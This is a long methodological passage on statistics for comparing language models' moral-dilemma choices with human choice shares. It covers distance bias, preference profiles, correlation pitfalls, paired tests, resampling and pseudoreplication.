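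Subtracting the average distance under the null from the observed distance reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *DefaultShift* (2026), a study of image generators, notes this limit and applies the correction to total variation, JS divergence and Hellinger distance. It estimates the noise by redrawing pairs of samples from the reference model's own outputs, subtracts that estimate, and keeps any negative results. The porter example, here with a human share of 60% and 30 answers from each side, shows why some bias remains.

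| True gap | Average observed gap | After subtracting the null (10.1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10.1 | 0 |
| 5 points | 10.7 | 0.6 |
| 10 points | 12.9 | 2.8 |
| 20 points | 20.4 | 10.3 |

Sampling noise adds ten points to the measured gap when there is no true gap and almost nothing when the true gap is large, so subtracting ten points every time halves a true gap of 20. In the uncorrected column, a perfect model and one that is five points off have nearly the same value.

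Squared differences allow an exact correction. With *n* people and *r* runs,

$$(\hat p-\hat q)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1} - \frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{r-1}$$

equals the true squared gap on average, whatever its size, as long as the answers are independent. For 60 of 100 people and 80 of 100 runs, it gives 0.040 − 0.004 = 0.036. A study should average these values over all dilemmas, negative ones included, and take the square root only at the end. The result gives more weight to large gaps than an average of absolute differences would.

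### The Pluralistic Moral Gap

Russo and colleagues used the absolute difference on their 1,618 rewritten Reddit dilemmas. They asked each model about 32 times per dilemma, once for each human judgment, whether the main person's behaviour was acceptable. The score is the gap between the human and model shares of "acceptable" answers, averaged over dilemmas.

They tested ten models at temperatures 0 and 1. They also tried a "council", which collects its answers from a mixture of the models.

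| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 0.29 | 0.22 | 7 points |
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 6 points |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | 0.24 | 6 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 | 9 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 | 12 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.34 | 0.29 | 5 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 | 5 points |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.31 | 3 points |
| Mistral Large | 0.36 | 0.32 | 4 points |
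| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.33 | 5 points |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.38 | 0.34 | 4 points |

Every score improves at temperature 1 without any change in training, probably because the extra randomness moves the models' shares towards the middle. The setting changes GPT-4o-mini's score by nine points, nearly as much as the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the ten models at temperature 1. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports a similar effect with LLaMA 3 on opinion surveys, where sampling answers instead of always taking the most likely one cut the distance from 0.098 to 0.073.

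Russo and colleagues' main finding is that models came close to people on dilemmas where at least 90% of commenters agreed, and that the gap grew as agreement fell. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the council. The researchers note that models often settled on a single verdict for these dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

The dataset has about 324 dilemmas in each of five consensus groups, from 50–60% up to 90–100% agreement. A forecaster that always gave the majority verdict would differ from the human choice shares by about 5 percentage points in the group with the most agreement and 45 points in the most divided one. So the gap widens as consensus falls for any model that reliably gives the majority answer, even if it doesn't misunderstand divided cases in particular.

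Averaged over all the groups, this majority forecaster would score about 0.25, and so would a forecaster that put 50% on "acceptable" for every dilemma. At temperature 1, seven of the ten models did worse than that, GPT-4o-mini equalled it, and o1 and o3-mini were barely better. The models' predictions evidently reflect something about the dilemmas, since they do well where people agree, but their overconfidence elsewhere cancels the advantage.

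Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, build a baseline of this kind into the score. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, including the Moral Machine, and divides a model's total variation from people by that of a uniform guess:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{TV(\text{people},\ \text{model})}{TV(\text{people},\ \text{uniform})}\right)$$

A perfect model scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. The porter model at 80/20 would score −100, because it is twice as far from the human shares as a uniform guess. The denominator would be zero for a dilemma on which people split exactly evenly, so Hu and colleagues use the average denominator for each dataset. The best of their 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. On the same scale, o1's result on the Reddit dilemmas would be about 8, but the comparison is loose because Hu and colleagues asked the post-trained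 models to state percentages instead of sampling their verdicts.

Russo and colleagues also tried to close the gap by telling the model to judge by a profile of moral values. They drew a profile for each run, based on how often commenters had mentioned each value in posts on the same topic. The average gap fell to 8 points, from 22 for the council. On the most divided dilemmas, it fell from 31 points to 5.

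That is a large improvement, but the final figures look too good. With 32 answers on each side, sampling noise alone would leave an average gap of about 8 points even if the model's true shares matched people's. In the most divided group, a model with a true share of exactly 50% would still miss by about 8 points in 32 runs. An average gap of 5 points is hard to explain unless those dilemmas had far more judgments than average. The value frequencies and the human shares also came from the same comments, so a test on new dilemmas would be more convincing.

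### High correlation with a large error

Some studies score models by correlation instead of distance. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* compared six models' judgments with people's on 80 scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime. The scenarios varied in how serious the crime was and how close the witness was to the culprit. According to the main text, the models' Spearman correlation with people exceeded 0.90, while the mean absolute error was 22.7 points.

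Both can be true because Spearman correlation uses only the order of the scenarios. Pearson correlation also uses the spacing between them, but it ignores any constant shift or stretch. In this invented example, each number is the share of answers in favour of reporting.

| Culprit | People | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family member | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Friend | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
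| Colleague | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Stranger | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

Both models' choice shares have perfect Spearman and Pearson correlations with the human shares, yet Model 1's shares are 25 points too low on every row. Model 2 would nearly always report, and its shares are off by 27.5 points on average, including 50 points for family members.

The paper's own results contain the same pattern.

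| Model | Mean absolute error | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 38.9 points | 0.976 | 0.832 |
| Qwen3 30B | 19.1 points | 0.967 | 0.905 |
| o3-mini | 15.5 points | 0.953 | 0.935 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.8 points | 0.939 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5 mini | 30.4 points | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4 points | 0.886 | 0.761 |

Of the six models, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranks the scenarios most like people do, but it also has the largest error. These figures come from the appendix and don't quite match the main text. The average error is 25.4 points in the appendix and 22.7 in the main text, and Gemini's Spearman correlation is below 0.90 in the appendix.

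Part of the error may come from a difference in the questions. The four annotators decided whether each case *should* be reported, whereas the paper describes the model answers in this comparison as predictions of whether people *do* report. The models endorsed reporting more than 90% of the time when asked what is right, but predicted it only about half the time. If the gap between "should" and "do" is similar across scenarios, it would add to the error without changing the ranking. The human data are also limited, since there were only four annotators and all four agreed in only 61% of cases.

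High correlations are easier to get when a study includes very different actions. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone, so a model can achieve much of that correlation by distinguishing mild acts from severe ones. In a later experiment led by Matthew Grizzard, 940 people rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models' ratings were again highly correlated with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations.

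Correlation is the right score for testing whether the same features of a scenario move the model's choices and people's choices in the same direction. It can't show that the model would give the same answers as people or that it could replace a survey. But if the model's error is mostly a constant shift, a researcher can collect human answers for some of the scenarios and subtract the model's average error on those from its shares on the rest. This would remove Model 1's error completely. Model 2's shares would also need to be stretched, and because its four shares span only 15 points, stretching them would multiply any sampling noise by four.

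## Comparing preference profiles

Each Moral Machine scenario has too few answers to compare choice shares, so researchers compare how much each attribute, such as age, affects people's choices and a language model's choices. They use the distance between the two sets of effects as an alignment score, or to measure how much a persona changes a model's choices.

### From random scenarios to average effects

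Suppose 2,000 scenarios each have young people in one group and old people in the other. Other details are random, such as which group the car must swerve to spare and who is crossing on a red light, so across many scenarios the groups differ systematically only in age. If respondents spare the young in 1,490 scenarios (74.5%) and the old in 510 (25.5%), the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of age is 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49, which is the value in the human data. When every scenario contrasts the two groups directly and respondents spare the young in a share *p* of them, the AMCE is 2*p* − 1, which ranges from −1 (always spare the old) to 1 (always spare the young).

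The average marginal component effect (AMCE) depends on the mix of scenarios it averages over. If people spare the young 95% of the time when everyone crosses legally but 55% of the time when the young cross on red, the effect of age is 0.9 in the legal scenarios and 0.1 in the red-light scenarios. The AMCE is then 0.50 if the two kinds are equally common and 0.82 if nine in ten are legal. A fair comparison uses the same mix for people and models.

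A population can have an AMCE of 0.5 even if nobody in it has a mild preference. This would happen if 75% of people always spared the young and 25% always spared the old, in which case each person's individual effect would be 1 or −1. A model that applies one rule consistently will therefore look extreme next to the population average, even if most people share its rule.

### Equal distances, different profiles

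Takemoto's 2023 study, which began this line of work, estimates nine effects: humans over pets, more lives over fewer, young over old, women over men, fit over less fit, higher over lower status, lawful over unlawful, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course over swerving. Together they form a profile, or vector. If *m<sub>j</sub>* is the model's effect for attribute *j* and *h<sub>j</sub>* the human one, the Euclidean distance between the profiles is

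$$D = \sqrt{\sum_j (m_j - h_j)^2}$$

Here is an invented example with three attributes.

| | Humans over pets | More lives over fewer | Young over old | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | |
| Model 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.60 |
| Coin flip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |

Model 1 exaggerates all three human preferences, and its distance is √(0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.60. Model 2 matches people exactly on two attributes and reverses the third, so its distance is also 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.60. The distances are equal even though Model 1 usually agrees with the human majority and Model 2 spares the old over the young 65% of the time. Cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two profiles and ignores their size, is almost exactly 1 for Model 1 and 0.74 for Model 2. It distinguishes the two models but doesn't detect Model 1's exaggeration,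 so a paper should report the effects themselves next to any single score.

### The distance between identical profiles

Each estimated effect has a sampling error, and squaring turns errors in both directions into extra distance. If the effects have standard errors *s<sub>j</sub>*, the squared distance is on average

$$D_{\text{true}}^2 + \sum_j s_j^2$$

With nine effects and a standard error of 0.02 for each, the second term is 9 × 0.0004 = 0.0036. Its square root is 0.06, so a model whose profile exactly matched the human one would typically appear to be about 0.06 away from it. The distance would exceed 0.08 about one time in twenty.

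An AMCE near zero has a standard error of about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of scenarios that contrast the attribute, so a standard error of 0.02 requires 2,500 such scenarios. If 10,000 scenarios are divided evenly among six attributes, the standard error for each attribute is up to 0.024. With 5,000 scenarios, it is up to 0.035. The human estimates add almost no uncertainty to the comparison because their standard errors can be below 0.001.

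This inflation hardly matters for a model whose preferences are far from people's, because a true distance of 0.50 becomes only 0.504. The measured distance still varies between batches of scenarios, with a standard error of about 0.02, so the distances of two such models would need to differ by about 0.055 before sampling error became an unlikely explanation. Differences in prompt wording add further variation.

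### Moral Machine studies of language models

In 2023, Takemoto tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on up to 50,000 scenarios each. The two GPT models' preferences were closest to people's, and PaLM 2's were farthest. GPT-4 mostly favoured the same groups as people, but more strongly.

About 95% of the GPT models' replies picked a case, compared with 80% for Llama 2. Takemoto dropped the other replies, so each model's profile covers only the scenarios it answered. A larger Llama 2 model gave almost no valid answers, so Takemoto left it out.

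PaLM 2 showed a slight preference for saving fewer people. When Takemoto asked for reasons, its answers often included the false claim that its choice would cause fewer deaths. A reversed effect can therefore come from misreading the scenario, and the distance between the human and model profiles doesn't distinguish such a misreading from a different preference.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), a larger study, covered 52 models and found that they sometimes exaggerated human preferences and sometimes reversed them. These are some of its effects, rounded.

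| Attribute | People | GPT-4 versions | Claude 3 Sonnet, 3 Opus and 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Women over men | 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The paper gives two different human values for the preference for women over men. For pedestrians, GPT-4's value is 0.4 above the human value and the Claude models' values are 0.5 below it. These differences add similar amounts to the distance, even though the models favour opposite groups.

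An update can also reverse a model's preference without much changing its distance from the human one. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers (−0.7), while version 002 strongly favoured pedestrians (0.7). The human value was 0.1, so the gap shrank only from 0.8 to 0.6. Updates didn't consistently bring models closer to human preferences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was closer than Claude 3 Sonnet, but Claude 3.5 Haiku was further away than Claude 3 Haiku. Larger open-source models tended to be closer than smaller ones.

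Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, examined the effect of size with 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The fitted relation between distance *D* and size *S* is

$$D \propto S^{-0.10 \pm 0.01}$$

where 0.01 is the standard error. A tenfold larger model is therefore about 21% closer to people, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 24%. Halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large (2<sup>10</sup>).

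Model size explains half of the variation in the logarithm of distance (*R*² = 0.50). A model's distance typically differs from the fitted value by 20–25%, about as much as the fitted value changes with a tenfold change in size. The fitted line therefore describes the average trend well but predicts the distance of any one model poorly.

The standard error of 0.01 is probably too small because it was calculated as if the 75 configurations were independent. Some are successive versions of the same model, or the same model with reasoning switched on and off. An analysis that allows for model families gives nearly the same slope with a standard error of 0.014. Takemoto also used unofficial estimates of the sizes of proprietary models, taken from a paper on detecting medical errors.

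The evidence that larger models are closer to human preferences is stronger than the evidence that the relation is a power law. A logarithmic curve has an *R*² of 0.47, but this isn't directly comparable with the power law's *R*² because one describes the logarithm of the distance and the other the distance itself.

The paper doesn't report how far coin-flip answers would be from human choices, which is a useful baseline. Based on the rounded human effects, that distance is about 1.1 to 1.2. The published coefficients, with size in billions of parameters, give a fitted distance of about 1.4 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.7 for one with 1,000 billion. The fitted line crosses the coin-flip range somewhere between 4 and 11 billion parameters, so typical models below that size are farther from people than random answers would be. Larger models may be closer to people partly because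 they interpret the scenarios correctly, as the example of PaLM 2 suggests.

Models with extended reasoning were also closer to people, but mainly when the models were small. The fitted reduction in distance is 30% at 1 billion parameters and 9% at 100 billion, and it disappears at around 500 billion.

### Trolley problems in 107 languages

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) wrote 460 self-driving-car dilemmas in English and used Google Translate to produce versions in 107 languages. They gave the dilemmas to 19 models, presenting the two groups that the car could spare in both orders. For each of six attributes, they recorded how often the model chose a default option, such as sparing the young. Their misalignment score is the Euclidean distance between the model's six shares and the corresponding human shares.

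Each share lies between 0 and 1, so the largest possible score is √6, or about 2.45. An AMCE runs from −1 to 1, so the same disagreement produces twice the distance. Scores based on shares therefore aren't directly comparable with scores based on AMCEs.

Only Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B scored below 0.6, on a scale up to 2.45 where lower scores are closer to human choices. GPT-4o mini was the farthest from people, mainly because it tended to pick the same side of an attribute nearly every time. Choosing at random would score about 0.5 against the worldwide human effects. This comparison is rough because Jin and colleagues used human data for separate countries, but it suggests that most of the 19 models were no closer to people than random choices would have been.

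Refusals complicate the scores too. GPT-3 refused about 12% of the time, and newer models refused more often, especially on gender. Gender was the attribute most strongly correlated with overall misalignment (0.87), so refusals leave gaps in the answers that matter most to the ranking.

The human data are also organised by country, while the model's answers are organised by language. For a country with several languages, Jin and colleagues calculate a misalignment score for each language and average the scores, weighted by number of speakers. Suppose half of a country speaks one language and half another, and the two groups spare the young 30% and 70% of the time, so the national figure is 50%. A model that answers 30% in the first language and 70% in the second matches both groups, but it receives a misalignment of 0.20 because each answer is 20 points from the national figure. A model that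 answers 50% in both languages matches neither group but receives a misalignment of 0, the best possible score.

When countries share a language, the model gets the same prompts for each of them. Its answers to the Spanish prompts are compared with human choices from both Spain and Mexico, so any difference between the two countries' scores comes from the human data. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that, without dialect-specific translations, their method only approximates country-level alignment.

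One study finds that, for most models, misalignment has little relation to how many people speak a language. But with 460 dilemmas per language, each attribute gets fewer than 80 on average, and sampling error alone could produce a distance of up to about 0.14. Llama 3.1 70B's scores for Hindi (0.51), Arabic (0.54) and English (0.58) are therefore too close to rank. Noise of this size would also make a real relation with the number of speakers harder to detect.

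### Kidney patients and the option to flip a coin

The kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues shows why a profile of separate effects can miss important disagreements. Its first experiment used 14 pairs of patients that McElfresh and colleagues had shown to people. In nine pairs, the patients differed in only one attribute: age, daily drinks or number of dependents. The models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They often differed from the human majority on dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents.

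The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of human answers went to the less popular patient. For most models, the figure was between 0.2% and 5%, and the highest was 6.2%.

Disagreements were more common when a choice involved a trade-off. Freedman and colleagues had 289 people judge 28 pairs of patients. These people generally put age ahead of drinking habits, while many models did the opposite. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age or health. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or health. People were more flexible, sometimes choosing an older patient over a young heavy drinker with a history of cancer.

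On the contested pairs from Boerstler and colleagues, the models gave more weight than people to expected years of life gained and hours worked after the transplant, and less weight to waiting time and obesity. The models also often did not trade off a patient's serious crimes against dependents or drinking.

These priorities depend partly on how the researchers asked the questions. In the main experiments, the model could see its earlier answers. When Dickerson and colleagues asked about each pair in a separate conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. Anyone claiming that a model over-weights drinking therefore needs to say whether the model could see its earlier answers.

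In one pair from the temperature check, the only difference between the patients was that one had one drink a day and the other had two. GPT-4o chose the lighter drinker in every run at temperature 1, but the heavier drinker in every run at temperatures 0 and 2. Five other models showed nearly the same pattern. Lowering the temperature should not reverse a unanimous choice, so something else probably differed between the batches, such as the order of the patients.

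In another experiment, people and models could choose to flip a coin instead of picking a patient. People used this option regularly across the scenarios, but most models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but far less than people. Dickerson and colleagues then tried other ways of expressing indecision, including "I need more information" and an option stating that both patients deserved the kidney. Some models responded to the wording, but indecision stayed rare. At temperature 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 flipped a coin almost every time, but they also frequently produced gibberish.

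The researchers further trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions, which raised the accuracy of the best one, Qwen-3-14B, from 45% to 66% when flipping a coin was an option. None of the four had flipped a coin before this training. Afterwards, more than 60% of their coin flips were on choices where the person had picked a patient, and they failed to flip one in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. A model can therefore come closer to the human rate of indecision while being undecided about different cases than people are.

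### Do models shift where people shift?

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* tests whether changing a scenario shifts models' and people's answers in similar ways. In one scenario, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. One variation spells out the good consequences of killing him, another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages your family. The shift is the share of answers that break the moral rule (here, "do not kill") in the variation, minus that share in the original. Averaging the shift over scenarios gives an average marginal component effect (AMCE).

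Most of the 22 models shifted towards breaking the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 scenarios, the average shifts were 12.2 points for a close relationship, 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for consequences. For most models, consequences had the largest effect, and the paper concludes that people and models are most sensitive to different factors.

The survey doesn't firmly establish the human order of relationships and consequences, because their 95% confidence intervals (5 to 19 points and 4 to 13 points) overlap heavily. The models' averages also come from the full dataset, which has 269 scenarios with a consequences variation, rather than from the 20 scenarios that people saw.

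The paper calculates the Spearman correlation between human and model shifts across the 20 scenarios, because their average shifts could match even if different scenarios caused them. With that many scenarios, a correlation must exceed about 0.45 to reach p < 0.05 in a two-sided test. The main results cover the best-aligned model from each of six providers. "Agreement" is the proportion of original scenarios on which the model and people fall into the same category (for the rule, against it, or divided).

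| Model | Agreement | Consequences | Suffering | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 (Mistral 7B) | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Three of the 18 correlations pass: OpenHermes on consequences (0.52) and suffering (0.61), and GPT-4o mini on suffering (0.50). None passes for relationships. If model and human shifts were unrelated, about one of the 18 would pass by chance. Picking the best-aligned models also makes high correlations more likely.

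OpenHermes has the lowest agreement on the original scenarios but the two highest correlations. The paper argues from this that agreeing with people's judgments doesn't imply shifting as they do. That may well be true, but 20 scenarios are too few to show much about how closely agreement and shifting are related. The correlations that miss the threshold also don't show that a model shifts in the wrong places. For example, the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-V3's correlation of 0.41 on suffering runs from about zero to 0.7.

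The human shifts are noisy as well. Each participant saw one of four versions of a scenario, so about 33 people answered each version. The difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of roughly 10 percentage points. For consequences, the published confidence interval implies that the measured shifts varied between scenarios by about the same amount, so sampling error could account for nearly all of that variation. There may be hardly any real differences between scenarios for a model to match, and the 0.52 for OpenHermes could easily be due to chance. More respondents would make each human shift more precise, and more scenarios would narrow the intervals around the correlations.

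## Testing whether two conditions differ

Suppose a researcher gives a model 200 two-option dilemmas under a default prompt and under the same prompt with a nurse persona added. For each dilemma and prompt, she computes the absolute difference between the model's choice share and the human choice share. The mean difference is 0.29 with the default prompt and 0.28 with the persona. The persona may bring the model's choices slightly closer to people's, or the drop may depend on which 200 dilemmas she used.

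### From 200 differences to an interval

She first subtracts the persona distance from the default distance on each dilemma, so a positive number means that the persona brought the model closer. The 200 differences average 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.15. On most dilemmas the persona therefore changes the distance by much more than 0.01, but the changes go in both directions and nearly cancel. The standard error and the 95% confidence interval are

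$$SE = \frac{0.15}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.011, \qquad 0.01 \pm 1.96 \times SE \approx (-0.011,\ 0.031)$$

The p-value is about 0.35. The interval includes a small increase in distance as well as a fall three times as large as the observed one, so the data don't establish an improvement. Showing that the persona has no effect would take an equivalence test.

Pairing matters because some dilemmas produce a large distance under any prompt. Suppose the distances have a standard deviation of 0.20 within each condition. If the researcher compared the two means as though they came from different dilemmas, the standard error would be 0.020 and the interval would run from −0.029 to 0.049. Pairing removes the variation that the two conditions share:

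$$SE_{paired}^2 = SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the two sets of distances, 0.72 in this example. An unpaired comparison would need about 3.6 times as many dilemmas per condition to be as precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using paired differences whenever practical, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

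### Which dilemmas the result is about

This calculation treats the dilemma as the unit of analysis, so the sample size is 200 no matter how many times the model answered each one. Miller justifies this by treating test questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Few dilemma sets are random samples, since researchers write or select the dilemmas. The interval is still the natural one for a claim about other dilemmas of the same kind, but it can't correct for a biased selection.

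A researcher who cares only about these 200 dilemmas can treat them as fixed. If the human answers are also fixed, the remaining error comes from variation between repeated runs. With 100 runs per prompt and choice shares around 0.7, the difference between two shares has a standard error of √(2 × 0.21/100), or 0.065, on each dilemma. The standard error of the average difference over 200 dilemmas is 0.0046, and the interval for the fall becomes 0.001 to 0.019.

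So the persona probably reduced the average distance on these dilemmas with this wording, but whether it would do so on a new set is unknown. A paper that uses the narrow interval to conclude that "nurse personas improve moral alignment" has used the wrong measure of uncertainty, because that interval applies only to these dilemmas and this wording.

### Which test to use

The paired interval works well for 200 distances because the average of that many differences usually follows a bell-shaped curve closely. Scores other than distances may need other methods.

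If the model is scored on whether its choice matches the human majority, each dilemma has a yes-or-no result under each prompt. Here is an invented outcome.

| | Persona matches the majority | Persona doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Default matches | 130 | 10 |
| Default doesn't match | 18 | 42 |

Agreement rises from 70% to 74%. McNemar's test, which *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) suggests for binary outcomes, leaves out the 172 dilemmas on which the prompts did equally well. The other 28 split 18 to 10. If the persona made no difference to agreement, each of these would be equally likely to favour either prompt, and a split at least this uneven would occur 18% of the time. The flip rate is 14%, but most of the flips cancel out, so a high flip rate doesn't imply a change in agreement.

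A permutation test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the persona has no effect, the two distances on a dilemma were equally likely to come out swapped, which would reverse the sign of their difference. The researcher randomly reverses the signs of the differences, recomputes their average, and repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the proportion of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed average.

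With five dilemmas and differences of 0.10, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 and −0.02, there are 32 possible sign patterns. Six of them give an average at least as far from zero as the observed 0.04, so p = 6/32 = 0.19. Even if all five differences were positive, p would be 2/32, or 0.06, so a two-sided version of this test cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold with only five dilemmas.

The bootstrap is useful for scores that aren't simple averages over items, such as macro F1, a correlation or the distance between two preference profiles. The researcher draws 200 dilemmas from her 200 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the difference in score between the prompts. She repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval.

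A bootstrap p-value requires one more step, because the resampled differences centre on the observed difference, not zero. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) uses a standard correction, which is to count how often a resampled difference exceeds twice the observed one. In the persona example, about 17% of resamples would exceed 0.02. Doubling this one-sided p-value gives the same 0.35 as before.

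### Resampling dilemmas and people together

The human choice shares also have sampling error, but this error often cancels when the two conditions are compared, because both use the same human answers. For example, if the model's share is above the human share under both prompts, raising the human share by a few points reduces both distances equally, so the difference between them stays the same.

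Sampling error in the human share doesn't cancel when that share lies between the two model shares. Suppose 60% of the population would report the porter's colleague, and the persona moves the model from 70% to 50%. Both prompts are 10 points off. If the share in the surveyed sample is 65%, the persona looks 10 points worse than the default, and if it is 55%, the persona looks 10 points better. When the same people answer all 200 dilemmas, a sample that leans one way can make one prompt look better throughout, and adding dilemmas won't average that out.

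To include this error, the researcher resamples both:

1. Draw 200 dilemmas with replacement.
2. Draw as many respondents as the study had, also with replacement, and keep each person's answers to all dilemmas together.
3. Recompute the human shares and then both distances, using the same drawn dilemmas and people for each prompt.
4. Record the difference in mean distance, and repeat about 10,000 times.

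*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* resamples participants and scenes this way for estimates that depend on human ratings. The resampled shares are noisier than the originals, which inflates the distances, but by similar amounts in both conditions.

If a separate group of people answers each dilemma, resampling the dilemmas is enough. The difference measured on each dilemma already includes its group's sampling error, so resampling the people as well would count much of that error twice.

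The number of respondents also affects whether a study can detect a difference. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted statistical distributions to datasets of toxic comments and offensive tweets that had five ratings per item. They then simulated one model that matched the human distribution exactly and another that deviated from it. For many common scores, 5–10 responses per item from each source were too few to distinguish the two models reliably. When the total number of responses was fixed, using fewer items with as many as 100 responses each could work better than using more items with fewer responses each.

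Distances to a noisy human reference behave differently from right-or-wrong scores, so this only seems to contradict Miller, who calls adding questions the simplest way to reduce the error. As in the earlier porter example, with 30 answers on each side, the measured distances of a perfect model and one that is 5 points off differ by only 0.6 points on average. With 300 answers on each side, they differ by 2.2 points. Adding items would make the estimate of the 0.6-point gap more precise but would not widen the gap. Extra answers per item help most when a model's error is similar on every item. If a prompt helps on some dilemmas and hurts on others, as the persona does, the number of dilemmas matters more.

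### Counting the same dilemma many times

Suppose the researcher repeats the whole persona study ten times with the same dilemmas and gets nearly the same distances each time. If she treats the resulting 2,000 differences as independent, the standard error falls to 0.15/√2000 = 0.0034, the interval becomes 0.003 to 0.017, and the p-value drops from 0.35 to 0.003. But she has learned almost nothing new about how the persona would do on other dilemmas. Counting repeated answers to one item as independent evidence is a mistake called pseudoreplication.

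How much the extra rows are worth depends on how similar they are. If each item contributes *m* rows and two rows from the same item have correlation ρ, then *N* rows carry as much information about the average as

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 2,000 rows with ten per item and ρ = 0.8, that is 244.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of researchers who analyse 1,000 completions from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises planning sample sizes around independent units, such as prompt conditions, rather than the number of responses. The easiest safeguard is to average the responses within each item and run the test on those averages.

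*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) averages within each prompt before testing, and reports that treating rows as independent would have inflated one effective sample size more than a hundredfold. But one of its analyses uses 195 rows that come from only 75 prompts, a lapse the paper discloses.

A mixed-effects model can analyse all the rows at once, estimating the persona's average effect together with random variation between items. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) recommends this approach for repeated model outputs. For the persona study, the mixed-effects model must let the persona's effect vary between dilemmas. If only the baseline varies, the analysis still treats repeated answers to the same dilemma as independent evidence about that effect.

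Different items can also be too similar to count separately, for instance when they are translations or variants of one story. Miller deals with this by clustering. If *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference on item *i* and $\bar d$ the average over all *n* items, the standard error is

$$SE_{clustered} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

where *c* runs over the clusters. Items in a cluster that deviate in the same direction add up before the squaring, which raises the standard error. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests.

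| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about shared passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (maths questions in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (questions about shared passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

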